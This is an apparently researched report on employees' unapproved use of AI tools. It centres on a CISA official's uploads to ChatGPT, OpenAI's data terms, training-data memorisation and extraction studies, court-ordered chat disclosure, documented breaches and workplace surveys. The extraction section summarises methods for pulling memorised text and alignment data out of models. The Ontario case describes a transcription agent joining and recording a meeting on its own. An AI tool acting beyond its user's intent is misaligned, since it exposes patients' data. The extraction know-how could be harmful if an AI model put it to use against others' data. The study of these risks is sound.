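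Limits on data are not enough by themselves. DHS had such limits from 2023, backed by training and supervisors' approval, but still came to suspect staff of giving sensitive data to commercial tools. It then blocked the tools, and within months the officials were describing FOUO uploads by someone with an exception to the block. Each rule left a gap that the other might have covered. A written exception allowing ChatGPT only for public information would have combined the two, with alerts to check whether he complied.

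Looking for unknown tools may still be worthwhile at other organizations. A company that has never blocked a chatbot and doesn't know which ones its staff use has a different problem from CISA's.

The online critics cited by Breen, who objected to "rules that bend for leadership", have a point, but other employees had exceptions too. A rule with a proper exception process has not failed just because a senior person used that process. The exception was fair if a junior employee with the same reason would have got the same answer, but CISA has not said how many people asked or how many it turned down. For an agency head, the simplest protection is to send the request to someone who doesn't work for him.

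## What happens to a document uploaded to public ChatGPT?

Under the DHS rules, a copy of a sensitive file on an outside company's system is a problem in itself. How serious it is depends on what the company does with the copy and who can access it. Wearn told ITPro that control is "lost in seconds". Politico reported that uploads to public ChatGPT go to OpenAI, so they can help answer other users' prompts.

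To test both claims, suppose an employee uploads an agency's unclassified software contract, marked FOUO, to a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a summary. Unless another date is given, the rules described here are those OpenAI published in 2026. They are the company's own promises, which outsiders have few ways to check.

### From the browser to OpenAI's servers

The browser encrypts the contract before sending it to OpenAI, as it does with data sent to nearly any website, so someone watching the network could not easily read it. OpenAI then decrypts it so the model can process the text. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, "in the US and around the world". The agency has no agreement with any of these companies about this file.

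The contract is now part of the employee's account. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, even if it is archived. ChatGPT can also save an uploaded file separately, in Library or Space. Deleting the chat does not delete that copy, so the contract may remain in the account.

According to OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload*, only the person who uploaded a file can see what ChatGPT takes from it, and only in that conversation. ChatGPT therefore does not search one customer's uploads to answer another customer's question. An uploaded file could help answer a stranger's prompt only if OpenAI trained a model on it.

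Some people at OpenAI may read the contract. The company lets authorised staff and contractors look at users' content for four purposes:

- investigating abuse or a security incident
- customer support
- legal matters
- improving its models, unless the user has opted out.

OpenAI says it logs every access. It also sends portions of some chats to outside providers for safety work and annotation (labelling text so that a model can learn from it). The terms give no figure for how often this happens, so outsiders can't estimate the chance that someone reads a particular contract. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used".

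OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that training on users' conversations is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that opting out keeps new conversations out of training, so an employee who changes the setting after uploading a document may be too late to protect it.

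The opt-out has two exceptions. If the employee clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on the summary, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the setting is off. OpenAI may also train on sessions from personal accounts in Daybreak, its access programme for sensitive cybersecurity work. The second exception mainly concerns security staff, since they are the most likely to use Daybreak.

OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. That may protect an official whose name and phone number are in the contract, but it protects the agency less, because prices and software versions are not personal information.

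If the employee deletes the chat, it disappears from the account at once and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company keeps some data longer for security or legal reasons. It also keeps content already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account, a practice that OpenAI's *US privacy policy* describes for users who allow training. De-identification removes information that identifies the user, but the text of a contract could still name the agency and its supplier. Backups may hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days, according to OpenAI's guidance for Enterprise customers. Deleting the chat does not change a model that OpenAI has already trained.

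### Consumer, business and government accounts

| | Consumer (Free, Plus, Pro) | Business and Enterprise | Government (FedRAMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by default | Yes | No | No |
| Opt-out | User can switch training off for new chats | Not needed; the customer would have to opt in | Not needed |
| Retention | Until deleted, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Set by the workspace, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Same as Enterprise |
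| Who can delete | The account holder | User or workspace administrator, depending on settings | Same as Enterprise |

The last row matters most to an employer. The agency can ask its employee to delete the contract from a personal account, but it cannot delete the contract itself or check that the employee has done so. If the employee signed up with a work email address, OpenAI's privacy policy lets OpenAI tell the employer that the account exists. This could help the employer find unapproved accounts, but not see the chats. If the account later joins the employer's workspace, administrators may be able to see its contents.

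Administrators of some business accounts only recently gained the power to view, export and delete users' conversations. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the change on 28 May 2026. Before then, only users could view their own conversations. The change probably applied to ChatGPT Business, formerly ChatGPT Team, OpenAI's plan for smaller organisations, because the old wording on retention matches what OpenAI wrote about Team in 2025. Enterprise customers already had control over retention, although according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*, chats are kept indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit.

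A business account still sends the document outside the organisation. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* quotes terms from July 2026 that allow OpenAI to run any business data through automated classifiers. The same terms let some employees and contractors see data that customers send through the API, the interface other software uses to reach OpenAI's models. The employer gets a contract with OpenAI and a way to delete its data, but it still has to trust OpenAI with that data.

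The government column describes a product that did not exist when Gottumukkala used ChatGPT. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise had received "Moderate" authorisation from FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies. In *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, OpenAI promises not to train on customer data and to apply the same retention rules as for ordinary Enterprise accounts.

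Agencies could still have bought an Enterprise account in summer 2025. In the first week of August, the same week as several of the reported alerts, OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce* offered one for $1 per agency for a year.

### What was different in summer 2025

OpenAI's usual deletion rules did not apply that summer. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for using its articles to train models, and the court had ordered the company to preserve users' chats as possible evidence. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company had to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including deleted chats that it would normally have erased within 30 days. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but exempted Enterprise.

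The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. In an update that October, OpenAI said it was still storing some user data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. Only a small legal and security team could see this data, and only to meet legal obligations.

Gottumukkala's uploads fall within that period whether they were in July or August. If he used a consumer account, as Politico's description of a "public version" suggests, deleting the chats would not have erased them from OpenAI's systems at the time. Senator Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. A request in August could have led OpenAI to restrict access to the files, but an order barred the company from destroying them. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it still holds the April–September data.

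The order did not affect training. OpenAI said at the time that consumer users could still choose whether it trained on their chats. The "DHS controls" that CISA mentioned may have included opting out of training, but CISA has not said so.

### How training text can come out again

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text. Most of what they learn is general, such as grammar and common facts, but they can also retain particular passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model then gives those sequences a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output such a sequence.

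Researchers usually test for this with passages of 100 tokens that they know were in the training data. They give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it produces the other 50. If the model gives each correct token a 99% chance, it has about a 60% chance of producing all 50, because the chances multiply. At 90% per token, the figure falls to about 0.5%, but someone who tried 200 times would still have a roughly 64% chance of getting all 50 at least once.

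Studies that take only the model's most likely token at each step miss these rarer successes. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that such studies leave large amounts of extraction undetected. It also cites earlier estimates that models may memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. These are averages for particular models and methods, so they don't measure the risk to any one document.

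A chatbot can reproduce a text exactly without having memorised it. In an example from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), ChatGPT exactly reproduced a line from *Star Trek* that was probably in its training data, but also some original prose that was not. Careful researchers therefore run the same test on similar text that was not in the model's training data. They count a passage as extracted only if the model is more likely to produce it than general predictability would explain. Similarly, when an employee says that a chatbot "knew" something from an internal document, the chatbot may have predicted it without training on the document, or a colleague may have published the information somewhere.

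#### Once or many times

Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this effect as the most widely corroborated result in research on memorisation, going back to a 2019 study by Carlini and colleagues. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a 2022 finding that models generated ten times as many memorised tokens when trained on data that still contained duplicates. Models seldom memorised text that was rarely duplicated.

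*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for personal details. The researchers prompted models whose training data included emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, then checked which real email addresses and phone numbers appeared in the output. Larger models reproduced more of them, as did models whose training data repeated them more often.

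Details that appear often may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as belonging to well-known people. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, controlled the repetition by inserting 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, into the data used to fine-tune four small models. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data.) They then gave each model the text that came before an item and checked whether the model supplied the address or number.

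| Model | Lowest tested number of repetitions at which at least half the items came out |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached at 50 |

VaultGemma's developers originally trained it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one piece of training data can influence a model. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the four models with a form of this method, they could not extract any of the items, even after 50 repetitions. The models' other work worsened to varying degrees. OpenAI does not promise this kind of training in its consumer terms.

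Neither study closely matches the contract case. The fine-tuned models were tiny by current standards, and they were partly trained to find and repeat personal details, which may have made leaks easier. Even an item that appeared "once" was used three times, because the researchers trained on the data three times. On the other hand, according to FictionalQA's review of earlier work, larger models memorise more and can do so after fewer repetitions. Models can also memorise rare text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) has a separate category for memorised sequences that appeared five times or fewer.

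#### Commercial chatbots

Chatbots are harder to test than research models because outsiders usually do not have their training data. They have also been trained further to behave as assistants, and *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) notes that such models don't tend to emit training data under standard tests. But they may still retain that data. When one researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface, it produced pieces of New York Times articles from its earlier training.

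*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers extracted nearly the whole text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Most of their attempts on other books began to diverge from the true text after part of the first chapter. An earlier study of models that anyone can download, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), found minimal memorisation of most books. *Harry Potter* and *1984* are famous and widely quoted and copied online, which makes them easier to extract than a contract that one employee uploaded.

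Another method recovers data used in post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model into an assistant and where customers' chats might be especially useful. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) did this by giving models only the hidden markers that normally surround a user's message. Closed services such as ChatGPT do not usually let users control those markers, so the method does not apply to them directly.

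#### What this means for the contract

If the contract appeared only once in the training data, the chance of ChatGPT revealing its private details is probably very small. A stranger would also need to know enough of the surrounding text to prompt for them.

The format and wording of government contracts make memorisation more likely. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that models often reproduce highly structured text and formal institutional language. But much of that language is standard wording found in thousands of public documents, so a model that repeated it would reveal nothing about this particular contract. The sensitive parts, such as the price or the security requirements, are the least likely to appear elsewhere.

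A model is more likely to reproduce text that appears more than once in its training data. An employee might upload each new draft of a document, or ten colleagues might paste the same contract into their own accounts. Removing duplicates from the training data would help, but slightly different drafts are harder to catch than exact copies. An address, password or project name that appears in hundreds of files is at more risk than any single file.

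These tests mostly check for exact or nearly exact text, so they are less useful for judging whether a model might reveal a fact in different words. No outsider has tested OpenAI's models on a known set of customers' private uploads, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of one customer's file reaching another customer through training.

### Chats as evidence in court

The lawsuit that stopped OpenAI deleting chats in 2025 also led to the disclosure of other chats. The news organisations in the case wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations, a number later reduced to 20 million.

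On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over that sample with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy was at risk. She noted that a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and how they may use it, also covered the logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

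Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI retains tens of billions of these logs in the ordinary course of business, so most users' chats were not in the sample. OpenAI said in November 2025 that the conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, which would exclude Gottumukkala's. The people whose chats were included had no part in the dispute, and some had presumably pasted in their employers' documents. De-identification would remove a user's name and email address more reliably than all the confidential information in a contract.

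The two sides now disagree about what OpenAI kept. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish the company for what they called "discovery misconduct", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding tools that could search them. A Ukrainian account of the filing, Сизов's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026), adds that OpenAI allegedly built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats for its own use before the lawsuit began.

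These are one side's allegations. If the database exists, it would be an example of de-identified chats remaining stored separately from users' accounts. If OpenAI deleted logs that it should have kept, outsiders cannot rely on a preservation order to know what the company still holds. In early November 2026, the case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which allows a judge to decide claims without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

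### Shared links, stolen passwords and breaches

ChatGPT lets users create a web link to a conversation. In summer 2025 it offered a checkbox that let search engines find the shared page. At the end of July, the magazine Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 of these conversations. OpenAI quickly withdrew the option and said it was working to remove the pages from search results. By then other people had made copies, and the news site 404 Media reported that one researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared chats.

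An uploaded contract could have appeared on Google only if the employee had shared the chat and ticked the box that made it searchable. An employee might have done this to send a colleague a summary, without reading the small print. Anyone could then have read what was on the shared page without hacking anything.

Stolen passwords can also expose an uploaded document, because a thief who logs in can read the whole chat history. In June 2023 the security company Group-IB said it had found more than 100,000 devices infected with password-stealing malware that held saved ChatGPT logins. Criminals were trading the stolen data on dark web markets. Group-IB sells protection against this kind of threat, and its count does not show how many buyers used the logins or what they read. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, would block many attempts to use a stolen password. An employer can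 require this step on an Enterprise account but not on a personal one.

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of their new conversations. The bug also exposed some payment details of about 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. A chat title like "Summary of firewall contract" can reveal what a document is about, but OpenAI did not report that anyone had seen uploaded files.

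In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier. The attacker took names, email addresses and some technical details belonging to API customers. OpenAI said the breach did not involve chats or passwords. A supplier can therefore lose data about OpenAI's customers, but Mixpanel did not hold documents such as contracts.

### How well the two claims hold up

The routes to disclosure are ranked here by the strength of the public evidence that chats or files have actually reached someone else that way:

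1. **Court orders.** Judges' rulings document the demand for 20 million chats. The recipients were lawyers bound by a protective order.
2. **Shared links.** Journalists found thousands of readable conversations through an ordinary search engine. Users had to create the links first.
3. **Faults and breaches at OpenAI or its suppliers.** OpenAI has confirmed two incidents, but they exposed little or no chat content.
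4. **Stolen passwords.** Criminals certainly trade them. There is much less evidence about what they do with the chat histories.
5. **Training.** Researchers have extracted a great deal of public and repeated text, but there is no confirmed case involving a customer's private upload.

Review by OpenAI's staff and contractors is hard to place in this ranking because the terms plainly allow it, but there are no public figures on how often it happens.

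A well-documented route to exposure can still be unlikely to affect a given file. For example, search engines pose little risk to an employee who never shares chats, but a reused password could expose years of chats.

Wearn's claim mostly holds. Once the upload finishes, the employer depends on the employee and OpenAI to protect the file. "Lost" is too strong a word for the employee's situation, since the employee can still delete the chat and may have turned training off beforehand. Wearn also said there is often no clear way to get the data back. Normally there is a fairly clear way to have OpenAI delete it, but the court order prevented that in summer 2025.

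Politico's claim is true, but in a weaker sense than many readers probably understood. If training was on, OpenAI could have used the documents to improve a model that answers everyone's prompts. That does not mean ChatGPT could look up the files for other users, and a model is unlikely to repeat the private details of a document it had seen once. It is not known whether training was on for the CISA files.

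## What harm has been documented?

Warnings about shadow AI often treat four different things as one. They differ in how serious they are and in what it takes to prove them:

1. A policy violation, in which someone sends data against the employer's rules or tries to. If software blocks the upload, nothing has left.
2. An exposure, in which data reaches a place the employer does not control. Nobody has to have read it.
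3. A confirmed breach, in which there is evidence that someone with no right to the data obtained it, or got into a system.
4. A measurable loss, such as a fine, a fraud or a lost contract.

If the officials' account is right, the CISA case was an exposure, because copies of the documents reached OpenAI. Whether it was also a policy violation depends on the terms of Gottumukkala's exception. Nobody has shown publicly that an outsider obtained the documents or that the government lost anything. The AI Incident Database's *CISA Acting Director Reportedly Uploaded Sensitive Government Documents to Public ChatGPT Instance* (2026) lists DHS and CISA among the parties allegedly harmed but describes no loss to either.

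### IBM's breach-cost study

The best-known figures on the cost of shadow AI come from an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors the study, analyses the data and publishes the results.

For IBM's latest Cost of a Data Breach Report, Ponemon studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. These breaches cost $4.99 million on average (IBM, 2026). According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), 43% of these organisations reported security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% the year before. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, about $400,000 more than the overall average. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the same figures, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) also reports the 43%.

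Organisations in the study reported that 49% of their shadow AI incidents caused data loss or compromise. Roughly one in five incidents led to a regulatory fine, a lower rate than the 32% for all breaches in the study's previous edition.

The rise from 20% to 43% is hard to interpret because Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, and some of the increase could come from companies looking harder for incidents. In the 2025 edition, another 11% were unsure whether they had had a shadow AI incident.

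IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) counts any AI use without employer approval or oversight as shadow AI. It defines a breach as an event in which confidential records are "potentially put at risk", so some of its breaches may be only exposures on the four-step scale.

Ponemon interviewed people who knew about a breach at their own organisation. The study includes no organisations without a breach, so it can't show how often shadow AI leads to one. It also left out very small breaches. The smallest in the 2025 edition involved 2,960 records, so a few contracts pasted into a chatbot would probably not qualify.

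The researchers estimated the costs, partly by extrapolation, and did not take them from the companies' accounts. IBM says that the sampling was not scientific, so margins of error cannot be applied, and that the sample probably leans towards organisations with mature security programmes.

#### The $670,000 figure

The claim that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a breach comes from the 2025 edition, which also gives a much smaller figure based on a different comparison.

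| Edition | Groups compared | Average costs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Organisations with high use of shadow AI, against those with low use or none | $4.74m and $4.07m | $670,000 |
| 2025 | Breaches involving shadow AI, against all breaches | $4.63m and $4.44m | About $200,000 |
| 2026 | Breaches involving shadow AI, against all breaches | $5.39m and $4.99m | About $400,000 |

The $670,000 therefore depends on how much shadow AI an organisation had, whether or not shadow AI played any part in its breach. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* wrongly describes the figure as the extra cost of a breach "caused by shadow AI as opposed to sanctioned AI". The 2025 report has figures close to that comparison. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $4.63 million, which is $170,000 more than the $4.46 million for breaches in which attackers targeted the organisation's own AI.

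Even the correct comparison does not show that shadow AI caused the extra cost, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Location alone could explain the gap. In the 2025 study, 11% of the organisations were in the United States, where a breach cost $10.22 million on average. The average for all the others works out at about $3.7 million. If the share of American organisations were ten percentage points larger in the high-use group than in the low-use group, the high-use group's average would be about $650,000 higher even if shadow AI added nothing to the cost of a breach. The report does not include a breakdown of the groups by country.

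Poor security could have the same effect, because a company that doesn't know what software its staff use will probably have more shadow AI and may also take longer to deal with any breach. The study found similar cost gaps for complex security systems ($740,000) and supply chain breaches ($800,000). Many of the same organisations may be in all three high-cost groups, so the figures can't be added together.

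It is also possible that expensive breaches lead to the discovery of shadow AI, because they bring in investigators who go through the logs and find tools that nobody knew about.

IBM acknowledges that it left out variables such as organisational characteristics and can't say how much of the results they would explain. Shadow AI may well make breaches more expensive, but this study can't show how much of the cost difference is due to it.

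### Samsung and New South Wales

The Samsung leaks of 2023 are the standard example of shadow AI, but the employees, like Gottumukkala, seem to have had permission to use ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *Oops* reports that the leaks came just weeks after the company lifted a ban on the tool.

Three people in Samsung's semiconductor business put company information into ChatGPT, according to Cybersecurity Dive, citing The Economist Korea. One entered faulty source code from a program connected to a measurement database and asked for a fix. Another wanted to improve code that identified defective equipment. The third turned a recording of a company meeting into text and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

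Samsung responded by limiting each prompt to 1,024 bytes, about the length of a long paragraph in English. In May 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). An internal memo warned that staff who misused such tools risked "termination" (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*).

Samsung lost control of the code and the minutes, but more than three years later there appears to be no public evidence that a competitor obtained either.

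In a more recent case, between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the Reconstruction Authority in the Australian state of New South Wales uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, which the authority had not authorised. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows about people who had applied to a housing programme for flood-prone areas. When the authority disclosed the upload more than six months later, iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* put the number of people affected at up to 3,000.

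The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* confirms that the upload affected 2,031 people. The spreadsheet included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information, but no bank details or passport numbers. The authority has found no evidence that the data is online or that a third party has accessed it, and it considers the risk of misuse low. It does not say how it discovered the upload.

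An exposure can cost money even if nobody misuses the data. The authority hired forensic analysts, contacted the people involved, offered them identity support and commissioned an independent review. It also restricted manual downloads from its core systems and introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. All of this took public money, though the authority has not said how much.

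The NSW Reconstruction Authority's public register of breaches lists the upload as an "eligible data breach", a legal category for breaches likely to cause someone serious harm. This seems inconsistent with the Authority's view that the risk of misuse is low. The register lists the period the information was available as "Ongoing".

### Two confirmed breaches

A privacy breach at an Ontario hospital involved Otter.ai, an AI tool that records and transcribes meetings. Patient information reached people who should not have had it. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes the breach.

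A doctor left a hospital in June 2023, but nobody removed him from the invitation to a regular online meeting about liver patients. The invitation had gone to his personal email address, against hospital policy, so it stayed in his calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on a personal device. The tool found the meeting in his calendar, joined it without him and recorded doctors discussing the diagnoses and treatment of seven patients by name. It then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the people on the invitation list.

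The hospital learned of the recording through that email. Scassa presumes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that one or more recipients reported it. The hospital contacted all 65 people on the list. Fifty-three said they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

The hospital also told the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't reply. More than a year after the meeting, the commissioner's office told the hospital that it should have made the request itself. By then the hospital had blocked such tools on its network and added AI to its privacy training. The office's letter mentions no misuse of the patients' information and no fine.

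The second breach did more obvious damage. In April 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, disclosed that an attacker had entered its systems through Context.ai, an AI tool that one employee used (Vercel, 2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but according to Context.ai's *Security Update*, the employee had signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions.

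Granting those permissions created an access token, a digital key that lets one service use another without a password. The attacker broke into Context.ai, probably stole tokens belonging to its users and used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, where the company keeps email and documents. From there the attacker took over the employee's Vercel account and reached environment variables, which are stored settings. Vercel called the variables the attacker decrypted "non-sensitive", but Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* says the attacker took customers' credentials.

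Forrester treats the Vercel incident as a case of shadow AI. That seems reasonable, although Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant such broad access, which The Record also reports. The incident didn't require anyone to paste a secret into a chatbot. Data loss prevention (DLP) software could have missed it because the employee gave away access rather than a document.

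### The GitHub leak

The "Private-CISA" repository, the subject of Senator Grassley's June letter, was a more dangerous exposure than the ChatGPT uploads, though AI played no known part in it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the repository's passwords and keys were unencrypted, and that the contractor had turned off GitHub's protection against publishing them. Dylan Ayrey, who created a tool for finding such secrets, said that one key gave full access to all the code in CISA's IT organisation on GitHub, and that attackers watch GitHub's public feed for keys. Anyone who copied a working key could have used it at once, whereas a stranger had no comparable way to open files in Gottumukkala's ChatGPT account. CISA was still replacing credentials more than a week after the security firm GitGuardian alerted it. The agency said there was "no indication that any sensitive data was compromised",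 so the public evidence again shows only an exposure.

### Is harm rare or hard to detect?

This thin record may mean that uploads seldom hurt anyone. Security companies report many policy violations, but few named cases have led to a confirmed breach. Neither of the two cases above involved a chatbot revealing one employer's document to a stranger. Otter.ai sent its transcript to a mailing list, and the Vercel attacker used a stolen token. If criminals regularly obtained uploaded files, some would presumably have tried to sell them or demand a ransom, and more victims would have come forward.

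Alternatively, employers may seldom find out. In the 2025 IBM study, only 37% of the organisations had AI governance policies, and 34% of those regularly checked for unapproved AI. The Ontario hospital learned of its breach because the tool emailed everyone about it, which a chatbot would not do.

The public record is also selective. Privacy laws, which cover personal information, required the hospital and the Reconstruction Authority to report their cases. A company that loses source code or a pricing plan may have no such duty. The Samsung leaks, for example, became public through the Korean press. IBM's study doesn't fill this gap, because Ponemon doesn't record which organisations took part.

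Both readings are probably right, for different kinds of harm. Stolen keys, extortion and identity fraud tend to come to light, so the shortage of public cases is some evidence that chatbot uploads rarely cause them. It is much weaker evidence about espionage or commercial advantage, which are the main risks with contracting documents like those in the CISA case. A supplier that won a contract because it had seen the agency's plans would have no reason to tell anyone, and the agency might never connect the result with a file uploaded to ChatGPT.

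## How common is unapproved use, and why do people do it?

In surveys, around half of office workers say they have used AI at work without approval or against company rules. Software that monitors work computers gives lower figures, though it counts something slightly different. Most evidence of both kinds comes from companies that sell ways to control AI use.

### What workers say in surveys

ITPro's 49% figure comes from a survey that BlackFog (2026) published on 27 January, the day of Politico's story about CISA. BlackFog sells software that stops data leaving a company's devices. It hired Sapio Research, which surveyed employees of larger companies in the UK and the US in November 2025.

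PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports a higher figure. Wakefield Research ran the survey in April 2026 for PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. TechRadar reported the results twice in June, first in *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* and a few days later in Udinmwen's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (2026), so a reader could easily mistake the one survey for two.

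The largest survey is an academic one, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at Melbourne Business School led the research, working with the consultancy KPMG. They surveyed 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, including more than 32,000 workers.

Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, cites two smaller Australian surveys from 2024, one by Deloitte Access Economics and one by Fusion Digital Agency.

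| Survey | Who answered | What they said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees in the UK and US, at companies with over 500 staff | Used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved | 49% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT in the US, UK, Australia and Japan, at companies with revenue of at least $500m | Used AI at work although they believed company policy did not allow it | 66% of those who had used AI for work |
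| Gillespie and colleagues | More than 32,000 workers in 47 countries | Used AI in ways that broke company policy | Nearly half |
| Deloitte | Employees in Australia | Used generative AI secretly at work | About 27% |
| Fusion | White-collar workers in Australia | Used generative AI without their managers' knowledge | 21% |

These percentages can't be averaged because the survey questions differ too much. Someone may use an unapproved tool openly, break policy with an approved one, or hide AI use that no rule forbids.

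PagerDuty's title omits that the 66% refers only to people who had used AI for work, and the company does not say how many people that was. About 91% of the sample had used AI in their personal lives. If a similar share had used it at work, the 66% would be about 60% of all respondents. Udinmwen's headline also describes these workers as "secretly" using "banned" tools. Wakefield asked whether they believed the rules allowed their use, so some of them may have used AI openly or within the rules.

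Another of PagerDuty's results is hard to believe. Of the people who said they had broken the rules, 48% reported formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. That would be nearly a third of all staff who had ever used AI for work. Yet 87% of respondents said their company's leaders trust employees to choose the AI tools that suit them. Some people may have misread the question or clicked through it quickly. PagerDuty's margin of error of 2.8 percentage points covers only chance variation in who was sampled.

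BlackFog's 49% may be too low for a different reason. In the same survey, 34% said they used free versions of company-approved tools. If an employer pays for ChatGPT Enterprise, an employee who uses the free version could truthfully say that the tool is approved, even though the account is not. BlackFog does not say how far the two groups overlap, so the share using either an unapproved tool or a free version could be from 49% to 83%. Some employers may also have approved the free versions.

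BlackFog also found that 51% of respondents had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. The attacker got into Vercel through this kind of connection. Slightly fewer respondents, 49%, used unapproved tools, so at least a few must have connected an approved tool without asking.

BlackFog's respondents also seem to use AI much more than most workers do. In its survey, 86% used AI tools for work at least weekly. Gillespie and colleagues found that 31% of employees used AI weekly or daily, counting only intentional use and not AI that runs in the background of things like email filters. Their survey was about a year older and covered many more countries and, presumably, smaller employers. Even so, a sample of heavy users will contain more unapproved use than the workforce as a whole.

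The Melbourne figure of "nearly half" could refer to all employees or only to those who use AI. TechInformed reports that 58% of employees intentionally use AI and that nearly half admit to breaking company policy with it, including by uploading sensitive information to public tools. If "nearly half" covers only AI users, then a little over a quarter of all employees admit to breaking policy this way. The 58% includes even people who use AI only once every few months.

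The two Australian figures are the lowest, probably because they are old and cover only hidden use. Jobs and Skills Australia supplemented them with its own consultations, in which workers in health, finance, law and other professions described adopting generative AI themselves, often without their employers' involvement or knowledge.

Unapproved use appears to be growing. According to the trade news site CIO Dive, three in five workers told ManageEngine, which sells IT management software, that they used unapproved tools more than they had a year earlier. The survey included 350 workers in the US and Canada. "More" could mean twice a month instead of once, so the result is of little help in estimating the amount of use.

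### What monitoring software records

Netskope's annual report uses telemetry (records that software collects automatically as people work) from customers of Netskope's security products between October 2024 and October 2025. In that time, many AI users moved from personal accounts to ones their employers manage.

The number of AI users in the average organisation also tripled, according to Netskope. The last column of this table applies the percentages to an example company whose AI users grew from 100 to 300.

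| Type of account | Share of AI users at the start | Share at the end | Number of people in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 78% | 47% | 78, rising to 141 |
| Managed by the employer | 25% | 62% | 25, rising to 186 |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 4, rising to 27 |
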